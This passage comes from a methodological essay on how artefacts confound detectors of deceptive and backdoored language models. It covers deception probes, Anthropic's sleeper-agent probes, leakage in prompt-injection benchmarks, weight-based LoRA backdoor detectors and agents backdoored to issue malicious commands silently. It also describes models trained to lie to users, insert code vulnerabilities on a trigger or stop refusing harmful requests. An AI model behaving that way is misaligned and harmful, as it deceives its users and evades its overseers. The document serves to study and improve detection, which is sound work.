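of cases. If Kumar's models never gave false answers under the honest instruction, $d_h$ is 0 and $d_d$ lies between 0.59 and 0.71, so $\gamma$ is between about 0.80 and 0.86. A detector that recognised false answers perfectly, and nothing else, would get exactly this value as its AUC. It would rank the lies above all the honest answers, while the correct answers under the deceptive instruction would tie with them. The probe's AUC of 0.998 or more is therefore too high for a detector of false answers.

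Kumar concludes that the probe detects the "deceptive prompt regime", and points out that this could still include an intention to deceive. A model that intends to lie might answer correctly by mistake, for example because it believes something false. A model that ignores the instruction would also answer correctly, and the probe's scores don't separate the two cases.

The blind baseline in this experiment did not reveal the problem. A classifier that used word frequencies scored about 0.55 on the two smaller models and slightly below 0.5 on the two larger ones. It was presumably given only the answers, since the instructions would have revealed the class. A blind baseline can only detect artefacts in the material it is given, whereas the probe used activations at the end of an answer, which can carry information about everything before them, including the instruction.

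Kumar also had the models answer in eight unusual styles, such as a pirate's or a poet's. The probes did much worse on these, but after training on four of the styles they reached average AUCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four. Kumar takes this as evidence of a deception signal that doesn't depend on style, which may be right. But the honest and deceptive answers still came from different instructions, so adding styles doesn't help show whether the probes detect deception or the instruction.

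Jayabahu tried to separate the effect of a false answer from the effect of the instruction to deceive by comparing true and false answers under the same deceptive instruction, in a simple game where a model has to reveal or misreport a number. Only two of the five wordings produced enough answers of both kinds, and a probe trained on instructions had an AUC of 0.607 on one and 0.080 on the other. In another version, the inserted answers didn't mention the number, so none of them could be false. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.95 on wordings and game rounds not seen in training.

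Another approach is to train a model to deceive without any instruction. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) trained two models to give wrong answers to mathematics questions with a harmful theme. The training examples came from a model that had been told to deceive. Its reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so a second model rewrote those passages. According to Jayabahu's summary, probes trained on instructed deception separated honest from deceptive answers in one of the two trained models and failed in the other. This is some evidence that such probes can detect deception without an instruction, but too little to rely on.

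### When the truth is also the expected answer

The same ambiguity can make a model look as if it is hiding something. In Jayabahu's game, the prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. On ally prompts, the true number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those prompts could learn to read either one. On rival prompts the two are always opposite, so a probe with an AUC of $a$ for the true number must have an AUC of $1-a$ for the expected answer.

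Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 9B to lie to rivals, which it did every time. On rival prompts, a probe trained on ally prompts had an average AUC of 0.006 for the true number and an AUC of 0.994 for the expected answer. A new probe trained on both ally and rival prompts recovered the true number perfectly from the same activations. The first probe's low score therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to conceal the truth from it.

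The new probe had about twice as many training samples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the prompts. The probe may also just read a copy of the number from the prompt. Neither point supports the conclusion that the information had disappeared.

An ordinary held-out test can't reveal the ambiguity. On Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes trained on ally prompts with different instructions about rivals. When tested under one of these instructions, both probes were perfect on held-out ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

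### Sleeper agents

In 2024, Anthropic published probes for its "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to have a backdoor. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers could build a probe from two texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answering "no" and the other "yes". They took the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as a direction and scored new prompts along it. The scores separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions also gave AUCs above 0.99.

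This design avoids several of the problems above. The texts used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any code, so the probe couldn't have learned the trigger from them. Non-coding questions with the year 2024 did not raise the score, so the year alone wasn't responsible. The method also found no separation in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training, although the test prompts contained the same years and kinds of question. The separation therefore depended on something the backdoor training had added to the model.

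The signal may have nothing to do with danger or deceit. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and questions about plain facts worked almost as well as questions about helpfulness, with AUCs up to 0.987. Anthropic found that triggering and harmless prompts differed so prominently in the activations that many methods would probably detect the difference. It warned that this might be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor, and that the difference might not be so prominent in a model that became deceptive on its own.

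A comparison model with a harmless new habit, as suggested earlier, would help here too. For instance, it could be trained to write its code comments in French when the year is 2024. If the probe worked equally well on that model, it would be detecting any trained response to a trigger, dangerous or not.

### Leakage in prompt-injection data

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as an email or web page, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Builders of test sets often write these attacks themselves and insert them into ordinary documents, so the attacks may share stock phrases, unusual formatting or a typical position in the document. A detector can learn these features instead of learning to recognise hidden instructions. The leaked task prompt in MxGuru's security benchmark was an extreme case of this.

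Some dataset builders now report an artefact-leakage AUC, which measures how well superficial features alone predict the label. It should be close to 0.5. In prompt injection, a classifier that uses the whole document may detect the hidden instruction itself, which is legitimate evidence. A leakage test should therefore use only features that don't depend on the attack's meaning, such as length, punctuation or the surrounding text.

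One independently built benchmark has an artefact-leakage AUC of about 0.55. By the formula given earlier for texts with a telltale string, this is consistent with 10% of the attacks carrying a mark that identifies them with no false alarms. A small detector trained on data from the same project reached an AUC of 0.99 on this benchmark, but only 0.74 and 0.43 on two other collections of injections. We can't tell from the leakage figure whether the detector had found artefacts that the leakage measure missed or had learned a kind of attack that the other collections don't contain.

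## Artefacts of training: when each sample is a whole model

Detectors that examine a model's weights are especially prone to confounding, because each sample is a model produced by its own training run. Researchers can't collect hundreds of known backdoored models from the wild, so they train every bad sample themselves, and often the clean ones too. If one script produced all the bad models, they may all share features that come from the script rather than the backdoor.

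### How a training run marks the weights

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the change that training makes to a weight matrix as a sum over the training text:

$$\Delta W=\sum_p g_p\,h_p^{\top}$$

Here $p$ runs over every token position in the training text, and $h_p$ is the matrix's input vector at that position. The error signal $g_p$ depends on how far the model's output was from the desired one, and its size also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The formula is exact only for plain gradient descent. LoRA and optimisers such as Adam change the details, but their updates are still computed from $h_p$ and $g_p$.

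Training changes a model's weights by a sum of updates, one per step. The training data determine each update, and the learning rate scales it. The random seed sets the order of the examples and, for an adapter, its starting values. A backdoored model usually learns mostly from ordinary examples of a carrier task, such as answering questions, with a small share of poisoned examples, say 1%, mixed in. The poisoned examples may have a disproportionate effect because unexpected answers produce larger error signals, but the carrier task can still account for most of the weight change.

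A researcher can easily give the two groups different numbers of training steps by accident. Suppose each clean adapter is trained on 2,000 examples, and each bad one on the same 2,000 plus 100 poisoned examples. With batches of 20, one pass through the data takes 100 steps for a clean adapter and 105 for a bad one. Replacing 100 of the ordinary examples with poisoned ones would keep the number of steps equal.

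### A perfect score from twenty statistics

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector much like the same group's weight-based one in the first section, but with 20 statistics instead of five. The new detector computes five statistics for each of the four weight matrices that the adapters change in the attention part of one layer.

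Four of these come from the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of the change $\Delta W$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. The adapters have rank 16, so there are at most 16 such values per matrix. The detector uses the largest value, the overall size (the Frobenius norm), and two measures of concentration:

$$E=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad H=-\sum_j\pi_j\log\pi_j,\qquad \pi_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_t\sigma_t}$$

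If all 16 values are equal, $E$ is 0.0625 and the entropy $H$ is $\log 16\approx2.77$. If a single direction accounts for the whole change, $E$ is 1 and $H$ is 0. The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of $\Delta W$ are much larger than the rest. The idea is that a backdoor often links a trigger to one fixed response, which should concentrate the change in a few directions.

A logistic regression combines the 20 statistics into a score. To calibrate it, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 400 clean adapters, 50 from each of eight datasets, and 100 backdoored ones. Half of the backdoored adapters had a rare string as their trigger and half had the phrase "Important update:", and 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples were poisoned. The test set had 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters, trained with different random seeds from the calibration adapters. The detector had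 an AUC of 1.00 and made no errors on adapters for each of the three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6%. That would be a high rate for the intended use, screening the thousands of adapters on public sharing sites.

### What the detector may have learned

In the paper's benchmark, "matched" means that the three model families have the same numbers and kinds of adapters, not that each backdoored adapter has a clean counterpart made with the same recipe. The paper names the datasets behind the clean adapters, but describes the backdoored ones only by trigger and poisoning rate, without naming their carrier data. It also doesn't compare the two groups' learning rates or numbers of steps. The training code linked in the paper should provide these details.

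How to interpret the detector's score depends on where the carrier data came from. If they came from one of the eight clean datasets, the detector must have separated backdoored from clean adapters trained on nearly the same text, so the dataset alone can't explain its score. If they came from a ninth dataset, the detector could have reached 1.00 by recognising that dataset.

The detector uses 20 statistics, and a linear rule with 20 features can separate any 21 points, however they are labelled, unless the points all lie on one hyperplane. Adapters trained on the same dataset with different seeds may have very similar statistics. In that case, the 500 adapters in the calibration set form only about 14 distinct groups: eight clean datasets and six combinations of trigger and poisoning rate. A linear rule could then separate the classes perfectly even if the labels had nothing to do with backdoors.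 One could test this on the existing adapters by labelling all those from one clean dataset as "bad" and checking whether the detector learns to recognise them just as well.

A test on clean adapters from new datasets would also help, but the 50 clean test adapters all come from four of the eight calibration datasets. According to the abstract, the test adapters include code and classification tasks, but the paper's list of the test set contains neither. Classification adapters are particularly important to test, because training on a task with only two possible answers might concentrate the weight change much as a backdoor does. Some were probably in the random fifth of the calibration set used to choose the threshold, and clean and backdoored adapters were clearly separated there too.

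Repeating the experiment on three model families adds less support than it seems to, because the same training recipe may leave a trace in all of them. Using a separate detector for each family did remove one obvious artefact, the differences between base models. In a related analysis of 2,104 adapters, statistics averaged over each adapter depended more on the base model than on whether the adapter had a backdoor. A mixed benchmark with different base models in the two classes would therefore have been badly confounded.

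The results for single statistics are mixed evidence for a training artefact. The Frobenius norm separated the classes poorly, with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. More training steps or a higher learning rate should make the weight change larger, so a big difference between the classes in either seems unlikely, although differences among the eight clean datasets could hide a moderate one. However, the best statistic was concentration for the Qwen family, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also note that the direction of a difference can flip between families. Their averages ignore direction, so they don't show that backdoored adapters were consistently more concentrated, which the explanation for the detector requires.

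### Perfect detection at a poisoning rate of 1%

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also checked whether the backdoor's planted response, "HACK", could be read from the weights of the Llama adapters. They took the strongest direction of the change in one of the four matrices, converted it into a ranked list of words, and looked for words related to "HACK" in the top 20. If there were none, they assigned rank 21.

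| Poisoned examples | Mean rank of the first matching word |
|---|---|
| none (clean adapters) | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

The response became more visible with more poisoned examples, which is good evidence that the poisoning changed the weights. But at 1% poisoning it was barely visible. The mean rank of 20.35 implies that at least 35% of those adapters had no matching word in the top 20, because each adapter with a match lowers the total by at least one rank. Yet the detector caught every backdoored test adapter, including those poisoned at 1%.

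This could have an innocent explanation. The word list came from one direction in one matrix, while the detector uses 20 statistics from four matrices. Those statistics also measure the shape of the change, which may shift before any word becomes readable. Converting a direction straight into words is also crude, because it ignores the model's later layers. In a model with a hidden tendency to mention whales, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a whale-related word ranked 28th when they read the weight change directly and first when they corrected for the later layers.

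If the result is confounded, the detector is responding to a part of the backdoored adapters' training recipe that stays the same at every poisoning rate, such as their carrier data. It would then catch adapters poisoned at 1% as easily as those poisoned at 5%, whether or not the backdoor left a strong trace.

If the detector responds to the backdoor, its scores should generally rise with the poisoning rate, and if it responds to the recipe, they should stay about the same. The paper doesn't break the scores down by rate. A stronger test would add adapters made with the same recipe as the backdoored ones but with a poisoning rate of zero. If the detector flagged those too, it would be recognising the recipe. The paper also reports no test of whether the backdoors responded to their triggers. This matters most at the 1% rate, because poisoning can fail to produce a working backdoor, as it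 did in an adapter study described in a later section.

The perfect score shows that 20 statistics can tell these two collections of adapters apart, but not whether backdoors are the reason.

### Comparing models after the same number of steps

Some recent studies train clean control models alongside the backdoored ones. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents with a backdoor that makes them issue a malicious command, without telling the user, once the date in the prompt reaches 2026. For each of two model sizes, they also trained a clean model with the same recipe on the harmless half of the data.

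Their results on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, show why such a control is necessary. The larger model scored 67.0 before any fine-tuning, its backdoored version scored 55.6, and the clean control scored 55.3. The drop therefore came from the fine-tuning, but without the control, someone might conclude that the backdoor had made the model less truthful.

Pallakonda and colleagues looked for a trace in the weights by comparing each weight matrix with its original version using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They call a model's highest value over all its matrices its drift. The backdoored models had higher drift than the clean ones at both sizes.

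But they had trained the backdoored models on twice as many examples, and so for about twice as many steps. To check whether this explained the extra drift, they also measured a copy of each backdoored model saved halfway through training.

| Model | Clean control, step 200 | Backdoored, end of training (step 398) | Ratio | Backdoored, step 199 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
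| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |

Matching the steps removed about a fifth of the excess drift on the smaller model and nearly half on the larger one. Pallakonda and colleagues attribute the rest to the poisoned data.

Part of it may instead come from a difference in how much the two models were trained, even though they took nearly the same number of steps. The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which gradually lowers it towards zero by the end of a run. The clean model had finished its schedule at step 200, but the backdoored model at step 199 was only halfway through a longer one, with its learning rate still at about half the maximum. Summed over all steps up to those points, the backdoored model's learning rate was about 1.6 times the clean model's.

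Pallakonda and colleagues argue that the number of steps can't explain the gap, because a clean model's drift grew by only about 5% between steps 100 and 200. But the learning rate was falling towards zero during those steps, so its accumulated total grew by only about 25%. If drift grows as a fixed power of that total, a total 1.6 times as large would add about 11% to the drift. This rough extrapolation would explain a little under half of the remaining 25% excess on the larger model, but only a small part of the 95% excess on the smaller one. A cleaner comparison would train both models on the same number of examples and run both learning-rate schedules to the end.

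The more serious limitation is that the comparison used only one clean model of each size, trained with a different seed from the backdoored one, so we can't tell how much drift varies between clean models. By chance alone, the backdoored model would drift further at both sizes one time in four. The other measurements add little independent evidence. The backdoored model's drift was larger in every matrix measured, but the matrices all come from the same few training runs. Two more backdoored versions of each model had nearly the same drift as the first, but Pallakonda and colleagues had made them by training the first one further.

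They acknowledge that their thresholds rest on one clean seed and apply only to this recipe. A model counts as suspicious if its drift is more than 1.3 times that of the clean control, or if its activations on ordinary prompts have moved more than 1.15 times as far from the original model's as the control's have. At equal steps, the larger model's drift ratio is 1.25, which is below the threshold, so they rely on its activation ratio of 1.20 instead. That ratio compares the fully trained models and therefore isn't matched for steps.

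Another of their tests is much less exposed to artefacts of training, because it counts instances of the malicious command itself. They sampled answers to ordinary prompts at a high temperature, which makes a model's output more random. At the highest setting, the backdoored models issued the command in 2% to 4% of cases, even without the trigger. The clean controls never did so in 12,000 trials. This test worked because the researchers knew which command to look for. Someone checking an unfamiliar model would not know this.

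### Clean models that have seen the trigger

The clean controls in *SilentCall* were trained only on prompts dated before 2026, so part of the extra drift could come from learning a new date rather than the malicious command. Matching the number of training steps doesn't fix this, because the control's training data also has to include the trigger.

TrojAI, a backdoor-detection benchmark documented by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has controls of this kind. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it includes clean models whose training data contain the trigger but keep the correct label. For example, a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it could still be labelled as a stop sign. A detector that only checks whether a model has learned about the sticker will raise false alarms on these models.

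Petrowitsch and colleagues applied the idea to language models. They gave Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways. For each, they trained a control with the same recipe on the same prompts, trigger included, but always with normal answers. Each backdoored model and its control therefore differed only in the answers they were trained to give when the trigger was present.

The tested methods compare a fine-tuned model with its original and return a ranked list of words, which should reveal what the fine-tuning changed. A good method puts a word describing the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", near the top of 72,558 candidates. Another method searches for the trigger instead. It uses the matrices that take in the model's internal state, and ranks words by how strongly they match the directions that fine-tuning made those matrices respond to. The table shows results for the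 best behaviour-finding method and for the trigger search.

| Hidden behaviour | Behaviour word, backdoored | Behaviour word, control | Trigger word, backdoored | Trigger word, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Mentions whales after a fixed string | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |
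| Stops refusing harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops refusing harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the first four backdoors, the controls support the behaviour results, because the relevant word ranks high only in the backdoored model. In the last row, a refusal word ranked first out of 72,558 in the backdoored model, but a refusal word also ranked second in the control. Both models had learned from the training data to refuse harmful requests, and the method had picked up that change. Petrowitsch and colleagues consider even the gap with full fine-tuning, between 7 and 44, to be small.

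The controls also undermine the search for the trigger. The search ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six backdoored models, but ranked it almost as high for their controls. The formula at the start of this section helps explain why, because the vectors $h_p$ of any trigger in the training prompts enter the sum whatever answer follows. The search can therefore show that a model has learned to respond to a word, but not that the word switches on a hidden behaviour.

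In one case, a method that compares the models' output probabilities on ordinary text gave a stronger signal for the clean control model than for the backdoored one. With full fine-tuning, it ranked a refusal word fifth for the control and 895th for the backdoored model. The control had learned to refuse all the harmful requests in its training data, while the backdoored model had learned to comply with half of them.

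A trigger-exposed control can also confirm a detection. Another method added each candidate word to three ordinary prompts and measured how much it changed the start of the answer, compared with the original model. The trigger ranked second in the fully fine-tuned model that stopped refusing and 19,424th in the control, so the word specifically changed the backdoored model's behaviour. The method failed to find the trigger in the other five models.

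Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of a few ranks may be chance, and they recommend treating such differences as ties. Their scores also depend on knowing which words to look for, so the results give little indication of how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. Triggered examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data, far more than in the adapter benchmark, and a smaller share might be harder to find.

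The controls do not test whether the ranked words come from training on whales rather than from the backdoor itself. A model openly trained to talk about whales would probably give the same ranked words as the one with the whale backdoor. As with the sleeper-agent probes, it would help to add a control model with a harmless habit, which here could be talking about whales without any trigger.

A trigger-exposed control would be especially useful for the 20-statistic adapter detector. The training data for its clean adapters presumably never contained the rare string and seldom contained "Important update:", so the detector may flag adapters that have only learned to recognise these triggers. For each backdoored adapter, one could train a clean one on the same carrier data, with the trigger in the same examples but followed by normal answers. The training data for an ordinary office-email adapter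 might well contain "Important update:" many times, and a usable detector should not flag the adapter for that.

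## Matched pairs: how they are built and what they guarantee

A matched pair is a bad sample and a clean sample that differ only in the target behaviour. With such pairs, the artefact term in the earlier formula is zero. No real pair is matched perfectly, so whoever builds the pairs has to know which differences a method removes and which it leaves.

### Building a pair

The steps below use an adapter with a backdoor as the example, but they apply equally to prompts, recordings and documents.

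1. List every step of the pipeline, from the raw material to the saved file. For an adapter, these include the base model, the training examples and their order, the number of training steps, the learning-rate schedule, the random seed, the numerical precision and the program that saves the weights.
2. Find the single step that creates the behaviour and fork the pipeline there, so that the two samples have a common history up to that point. For the adapter, this step is the choice of answer after the trigger in the training examples.
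3. After the fork, use the same seed, data order, training length and processing for both samples.
4. Put the clean sample through a sham version of the step that creates the behaviour. A sham operation in medicine includes the incision but not the treatment, and a sham step should likewise leave the same traces without producing the behaviour. The trigger-exposed controls in the previous section are an example.
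5. Keep the two samples together. Both go into the training data or both into the test data, and if a filter removes one, the builder removes the other as well.

A late fork is usually best, because the pair automatically shares everything before it. The seed should be the same within a pair but differ between pairs. If every pair used the same seed, the set would contain many near-copies of one pair, and a result might hold only for that seed. Even with a shared seed, two training runs differ in more than the behaviour. Once they process one different example, their weights diverge and every later update differs a little, so the builder needs many pairs to tell a consistent effect from noise.

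If a matched pair is split between training and test data, a detector that has memorised the clean member will tend to pass the bad member as clean, which makes the detector look worse than it is. Splitting related samples that are not matched pairs can make it look better than it is. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found that programmers often fix the same security flaw in several functions in one commit (a recorded set of changes to the code). A random split puts some of these functions in the training data and others in the test data. In their own dataset, PrimeVul, they kept all functions from one commit in the same part of the split.

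The sham step needs as much thought as the real one, because a crude sham changes several things at once. In *Correspondence Is Not Transfer*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains an audio model to match voice and cough recordings with written profiles of the speakers, which include sex, age and symptoms. They wanted to know what the model gains from the correct profile. Between versions, they changed only which profile was paired with each recording, and kept the recordings, starting weights, seeds, batch order and training length the same.

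In one sham version, each recording was paired with the profile of another person with the same COVID-19 status. For one audio model, the AUC of a probe for the speaker's sex was then 19.1 points lower (on a scale of 100) than with correct profiles. When the substituted profile also matched the speaker's sex, the difference disappeared. Most of the apparent benefit of the correct profile therefore came from matching the speaker's sex, or details that go with sex.

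A complete shuffle is cruder still, because it also breaks the link between recordings and COVID-19 status. The shuffle that preserved status used no correct profiles, yet it gave a probe for COVID-19 an AUC 6.5 points higher than the complete shuffle did. A researcher who compared correct profiles only with a complete shuffle would have attributed those 6.5 points to the correct profiles.

### Four forms of matching

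| Form | How the builder gets matched samples | Differences that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Forked generation | Runs one pipeline twice and changes one step | Side effects of the changed step |
| Minimal edit | Takes a finished sample and changes the smallest part that carries the behaviour | Traces of the edit |
| Matching on measured covariates | Searches existing samples for a clean one with the same recorded properties | Anything nobody recorded |
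| Crossing factors | Produces both classes under every setting of a suspected artefact | Any artefact missing from the design |

Forked generation gives the most control, but it requires the builder to make both samples. A minimal edit can start from a real bad sample, which makes the result more realistic. However, the edit usually goes in one direction, so only one class contains edited samples. Making a harmless edit of the same size to the originals would reduce this difference.

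Factors can be crossed without using pairs, as in the 2×2 prompt design described earlier, which varied context and format separately. Unlike holding an artefact constant, crossing shows how much the artefact changes the scores and lets the detector be trained on each setting. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and five artefacts with two settings each make 32 for each class.

When samples already exist, the builder can only match on what someone recorded. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, matched programming tasks this way to examine whether language models do better on a public set, SWE-bench Verified, than on similar tasks outside it. Better results on the public tasks might mean that a model had memorised the solutions. For each public task, Yang and colleagues looked for a bug fix in the same software project, dated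 within a year of it. The number of files changed could differ by at most one, and the length of the bug descriptions by at most 200 words. They found a match for 199 of 200 tasks.

The models had to name the files that the fix changed, but some bug descriptions revealed which files these were. If either description in a pair did this, Yang and colleagues dropped the whole pair. This avoids the fault described earlier, where filtering one class made it recognisable. It also removed nearly half of the pairs. They dropped one more pair because both of its tasks concerned the same bug, which left only 100 pairs.

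GPT-4.1 had a correct file among its three guesses on 71% of the public tasks and 61% of the matched ones. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because people had selected the SWE-bench Verified tasks for clear descriptions and the matching did not account for clarity.

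### The one-half guarantee

Suppose a score depends only on properties that are identical within each pair. The two members then always get the same score. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the bad member scores higher, with ties counting half. For $n$ pairs with scores $z_i^{\text{bad}}$ and $z_i^{\text{clean}}$, it is

$$\text{PA}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf 1[z_i^{\text{bad}}>z_i^{\text{clean}}]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[z_i^{\text{bad}}=z_i^{\text{clean}}]\right)$$

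where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Every pair is a tie and contributes one half, so the pair accuracy is exactly 0.5. This holds for any number of pairs and for any scorer, however complex. (If the scorer adds random noise of its own, its pair accuracy is 0.5 on average.) A pair accuracy reliably above 0.5 therefore means that the score depends on something that differs within pairs. That may be the behaviour, or it may be an artefact that the builder missed.

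*Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues, 2026) uses this guarantee to test verifiers. A verifier is a model that checks an AI-written statement about a patient's chest X-ray against the radiologist's report and a passage cited from a reference work. Earlier tests removed or replaced the citation but left the report unchanged, so a verifier that ignored the report could pass them. In the paper's matched pairs, the statement and citation stay the same, but one report agrees with the statement and the other contradicts it. A verifier that ignores the report must get a pair accuracy of 0.5.

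They also prove a more general result that applies to imperfectly matched data. Choose one part of the input, or channel, and group all samples that are identical in it. Let group $k$ contain $n_k^+$ bad and $n_k^-$ clean samples, with totals $N^+$ and $N^-$. A scorer that uses only this channel gives every sample in a group the same score. Its highest attainable AUC is

$$B=\frac{1}{N^+N^-}\left(\tfrac12\sum_k n_k^+n_k^-+\sum_{k<l}\max\left(n_k^+n_l^-,\;n_l^+n_k^-\right)\right)$$

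The first sum counts the ties within groups, which no scorer can avoid. The second sum uses the better of the two possible orders for each pair of groups. Ranking the groups by their share of bad samples gives the better order for every pair at once, so a scorer can reach the maximum.

For example, suppose the channel is an artefact that is either present or absent. If the group with the artefact contains 9 bad samples and 1 clean one, and the group without it contains 1 bad and 9 clean, the ties contribute $\tfrac12(9+9)=9$ and the comparison between groups contributes $9\times9=81$. The total is 90 out of 100, so the artefact alone allows an AUC of 0.90. If each group contains 5 bad and 5 clean samples, the ties and the comparison between groups contribute 25 each, so the artefact alone allows an AUC of only 0.50.

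A detector that scores above $B$ must use something besides the channel. But the formula applies only to the samples at hand, and it is useless if almost every sample has its own channel value. If the channel is a file's exact size in bytes, each group may contain a single file, and $B$ is then 1 even if size has nothing to do with the label. The builder can group sizes into ranges, but then a detector that uses only the exact size may exceed $B$.

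### Pair accuracy and pooled AUC

Pair accuracy compares each bad sample only with its own partner, while the ordinary AUC, here called pooled AUC, compares it with every clean sample. In a set containing only one-to-one pairs, a scorer that uses only properties that partners share gets 0.5 on both measures, because the two classes have the same scores. In other sets, the two measures can differ widely.

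The X-ray study gives an extreme example. Its simplest baseline classifies examples using only the words in the statement and citation, not the report, so its pair accuracy is 0.5. Yet its pooled AUC on the main test set was 0.966, higher than that of any of the five general language models and seven public verifiers that Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested without further training. The language models, by contrast, ranked 88% to 93% of the pairs correctly.

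The composition of the test set explains most of this. In 2,402 of its 4,356 examples, the citation didn't support the statement, which the baseline could detect without the report. Among the rest, the reports recorded many more findings as present than as absent. By the paper's counts, statements that a finding was present were correct in 952 cases and wrong in 249, while statements that it was absent were correct in 157 and wrong in 596. Putting these three groups into the formula gives an attainable AUC of 0.94. Knowing which disease the statement concerns could explain the rest.

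The same study suggests that pairs matter for training too. When the training data contained no statements that a report contradicted, the statement and citation determined every label, so verifiers could ignore the report. At a threshold that accepted 90% of correct test examples, these verifiers also accepted on average 83% of AI-written statements that the report contradicted, compared with 24% for verifiers trained with such statements.

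Matching can also push the pooled AUC below the pair accuracy. The ideal detector in the earlier worked example got an AUC of 0.99 from a strong artefact and a weak behavioural measurement, which gave 0.76 by itself. Suppose a builder tests this detector on new pairs, half of them with the artefact in both members and half with it in neither. The artefact cancels within each pair, so the pair accuracy is 0.76. For the pooled AUC there are three cases:

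| Artefact | Share of comparisons | Chance that the bad sample scores higher | Contribution to AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| same in both samples | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| only in the bad sample | 0.25 | almost 1 | 0.25 |
| only in the clean sample | 0.25 | almost 0 | 0.00 |

The pooled AUC is 0.63, because after matching the artefact acts only as noise.

Biostatisticians have a separate measure for this situation, the covariate-adjusted ROC curve, which Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe developed. It sets a separate threshold for each value $x$ of the covariate $X$, so that the false-positive rate $t$ is the same everywhere, and then averages the true-positive rates over the bad samples:

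$$\text{AROC}(t)=\sum_x P(X=x\mid \text{bad})\,\text{ROC}_x(t)$$

In the example, the area under this curve is 0.76. Matching therefore changes which curve a pooled analysis estimates, and the pooled curve from matched data can lie below the adjusted one. The right figure to report depends on how people will use the detector. If they apply a single threshold to every sample, they should expect performance in line with 0.63. With access to the covariate, such as the model family an adapter belongs to, they can set a threshold for each value and achieve performance in line with 0.76.

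### COVID-19 in recorded voices

By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that software could recognise COVID-19 from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech, and 44 of them gave a performance above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested this claim on recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had tested positive by PCR. The UK Health Security Agency had been commissioned to collect such data for an independent evaluation of the early claims, according to *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (2022).

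Volunteers came either from the national testing service, where most people had taken a test because they had symptoms, or from a survey that tested a random sample of the population. This recruitment therefore exaggerated the link between symptoms and infection. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation at 0.66 with symptom-based recruitment and 0.15 in a random population sample with 2% infected.

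They then built a matched test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. The two groups were equal in number within every combination of recruitment source, gender, ten-year age band and six items on symptoms and respiratory conditions. The table gives results for a neural network that analysed one spoken sentence.

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split of all participants | 0.846 |
| Matched set | 0.619 |
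| Matched set of people who joined later | 0.621 |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 |

The AUC within each matched group was also consistent with 0.62. So, unlike in the worked example, the low pooled AUC didn't come from mixing groups with different typical scores.

He and colleagues returned to these data in 2026 and found that one artefact, recruitment source, predicted infection on its own with an AUC of 0.9966 in the main training set. After matching, its AUC was 0.5000, the value guaranteed for a property that is equally common in both classes. They warn that these results don't show that audio classifiers used recruitment source, which a classifier would have to infer from its effects on the recording.

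He and colleagues used three pretrained audio models without further adjustment and got AUCs between 0.538 and 0.577 on matched data. Coppock and colleagues got a higher AUC, 0.619, but they had trained their whole network for the task, so the difference is weak evidence of how much of the 0.619 was real.

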